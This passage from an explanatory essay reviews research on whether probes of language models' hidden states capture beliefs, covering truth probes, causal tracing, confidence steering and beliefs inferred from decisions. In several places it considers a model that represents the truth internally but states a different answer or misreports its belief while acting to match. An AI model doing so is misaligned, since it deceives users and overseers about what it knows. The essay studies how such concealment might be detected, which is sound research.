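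Adding the first two inequalities gives Paris + Tokyo + France + Japan + 2b > 0. Adding the last two gives the same sum but requires it to be below zero, so the inequalities can't all hold. A linear probe can therefore judge such statements correctly only if earlier layers of the model have already combined the city with the country. A multilayer probe could combine them itself. If the test uses cities absent from the training data, the linear probe can't have memorised the pairs either.

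### Other properties that fit the labels

Even if the model did the computation, the probe may have found a property other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested two early kinds of truth probe and found that the probes failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to negated statements. They also argue that the probes would face conceptual problems even if language models have beliefs, because many properties besides truth can match the training labels.

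Suppose most people believe nearly all the true statements in a training set and few of the false ones. A probe for "widely believed" and a probe for "true" would then give almost the same outputs, and both could be well calibrated on similar statements. They would differ on common misconceptions, where the "widely believed" probe would give high probabilities to false statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, and they reject several arguments that models can't have them. In a second paper, they propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Good calibration is relevant to accuracy, but it can't establish use, which requires that the representation help determine what the model does.

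### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Its probe reads the last layer at the end of a question and estimates P(IK), the probability that the model will answer correctly. The study tested whether the probe's output depends on the same parts of the model as the answer does.

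One of their methods, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?":

1. The first run is normal.
2. In the second, the researchers replace the input vectors for the name with zeros, so the model can't tell whom the question is about.
3. The third is the same as the second, except that they restore one hidden state from the first run.

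If the probe and the answer depend on the same parts of the model, restoring a hidden state should reverse the same fraction of the drop in each. Suppose removing the name lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.1 and the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring a state brings the probe's output halfway back, to 0.6, it should also bring the answer's probability halfway back, to 0.45. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. In another test, the researchers switched off whole components one at a time. The effects on the probe predicted the effects on accuracy better than chance for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

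Teplica and colleagues conclude that the probe draws on the model's process for answering questions, and that the model has no separate machinery for estimating uncertainty. This counts against the idea that one part of the model represents the truth while another part produces a different answer. But the test is not decisive, because the probe and the answer both depend on the name. Removing and restoring it would affect them together even if the probe detected only whether a person was famous. The two effects also did not always match. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer.

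*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One linear probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of this size usually have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03.

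The two quantities can be related even if their probes' weights are perpendicular. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that always rise and fall together. A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second have perpendicular weights, but they can give identical outputs.

A second measure in the study is less open to this problem. It measures how similar the average difference between hidden states with high and low stated confidence is to the average difference between those with high and low accuracy. In the two-number example, this similarity would be 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, which is well above chance but far from a close match.

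When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they describe using hidden states from the end of the prompt, apparently before the model had started to reason. The reversal may have more to do with the prompt's wording.

Miao and Ungar then changed the stated confidence by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model writes:

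new h = h + αv

To find v, they asked each question with 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence, then averaged these differences over questions. The number α sets the strength of the steering. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% without steering, 86% with α = 0.75 and 18% with α = −0.75. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the confidence the model states.

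They also chose a separate α for each question to make the stated confidence match the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE measured against each question's success rate fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

The steering results don't establish the paper's conclusion that poor stated confidence is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. They show that steering along the confidence direction can make the model state a number the researcher chose in advance, and this would work equally well if the number came from another model or a person. The paper doesn't test steering along the accuracy probe's direction. If that changed the model's answers or its stated confidence, it would be evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

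### Beliefs inferred from decisions

People often infer beliefs from actions. Someone who says rain is unlikely but takes an umbrella may think it more likely than they admit. Yamin and colleagues applied this idea to medical diagnosis. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate session, they asked for a diagnosis and let the model decline to make one.

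If a model's stated probability summarises everything it has concluded about a patient, its diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient has the condition. Suppose the model gives each patient in two groups a 30% probability of having the condition, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the condition is more common in that group, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. This comparison doesn't use a trained probe, so the extra information can't have come from a probe's labels.

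The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setting and task, the diagnosis added information beyond the stated probability, even after the stated probabilities were recalibrated. The gains were mostly small. Adding the diagnosis reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

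A later study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), tested whether a single number can explain many different responses. Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 patients, 500 situations in the party game Werewolf and 500 social science experiments. Three of the questions were different ways of asking about a probability, and the other 13 required a decision. For example, a model might have to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, given how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

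Their statistical model assumes that a language model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. The chance that it takes a given action follows

logit(chance of acting) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and α and β are constants for each question. The stated probability varies randomly around z. The researchers estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing gives 50%.

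They then estimated z from one stated probability alone. For the best models, this kept over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other responses gave. For example, if all the other responses order 90% of pairs correctly, one stated probability would order at least 86% correctly. For weaker models, one stated probability kept much less of the improvement.

### How both findings can hold

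A stated probability can summarise a model's belief well even though a probe often gives a better probability. Smolin and Wilder measured how well the stated number predicts the model's behaviour, while studies of probes measure how well a number predicts the truth. Suppose a model states 93%, accepts bets as if the chance were 93%, and is right 70% of the time. Its stated probability accurately reports an overconfident belief. A probe that gives 0.70 would predict the truth better, but it would be worse at predicting how the model will bet. Similarly, an insurer can use facts about a driver to predict accidents better than the driver can, without finding out what the driver believes.

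The studies also use different measures and models. Smolin and Wilder's 90% concerns the order of predictions, so it could be just as high if every probability a model stated were too extreme. Miao and Ungar's models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the best summaries came from much more capable systems such as GPT-5.6 Terra. In both studies, the probabilities stated by weak models were poor guides to other things about those models.

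The two studies of decisions are compatible as well. If every response is a slightly noisy expression of the same belief, a second response adds information for the same reason that a second thermometer reading does. A diagnosis can then improve on a stated probability even if the model isn't misreporting its belief. Neither test would detect a model that consistently misreported its belief and acted to match, which only evidence from inside the model could reveal.

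A model's beliefs can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A probe applied before the reasoning may therefore differ from the probability stated afterward because the model has changed its estimate, not because it is concealing one.

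To test the belief argument directly, researchers could check whether the probe's output predicts a model's bets better than the model's stated probability does, and whether steering along the probe's direction changes the answers, stated probabilities and bets together. If both were true, that would be good evidence that the probe had found something that works as a belief. If the probe predicted the truth but not the bets, and steering changed nothing, it would still be useful for estimating when the model is right, but it would be using information that the model contains and doesn't act on.
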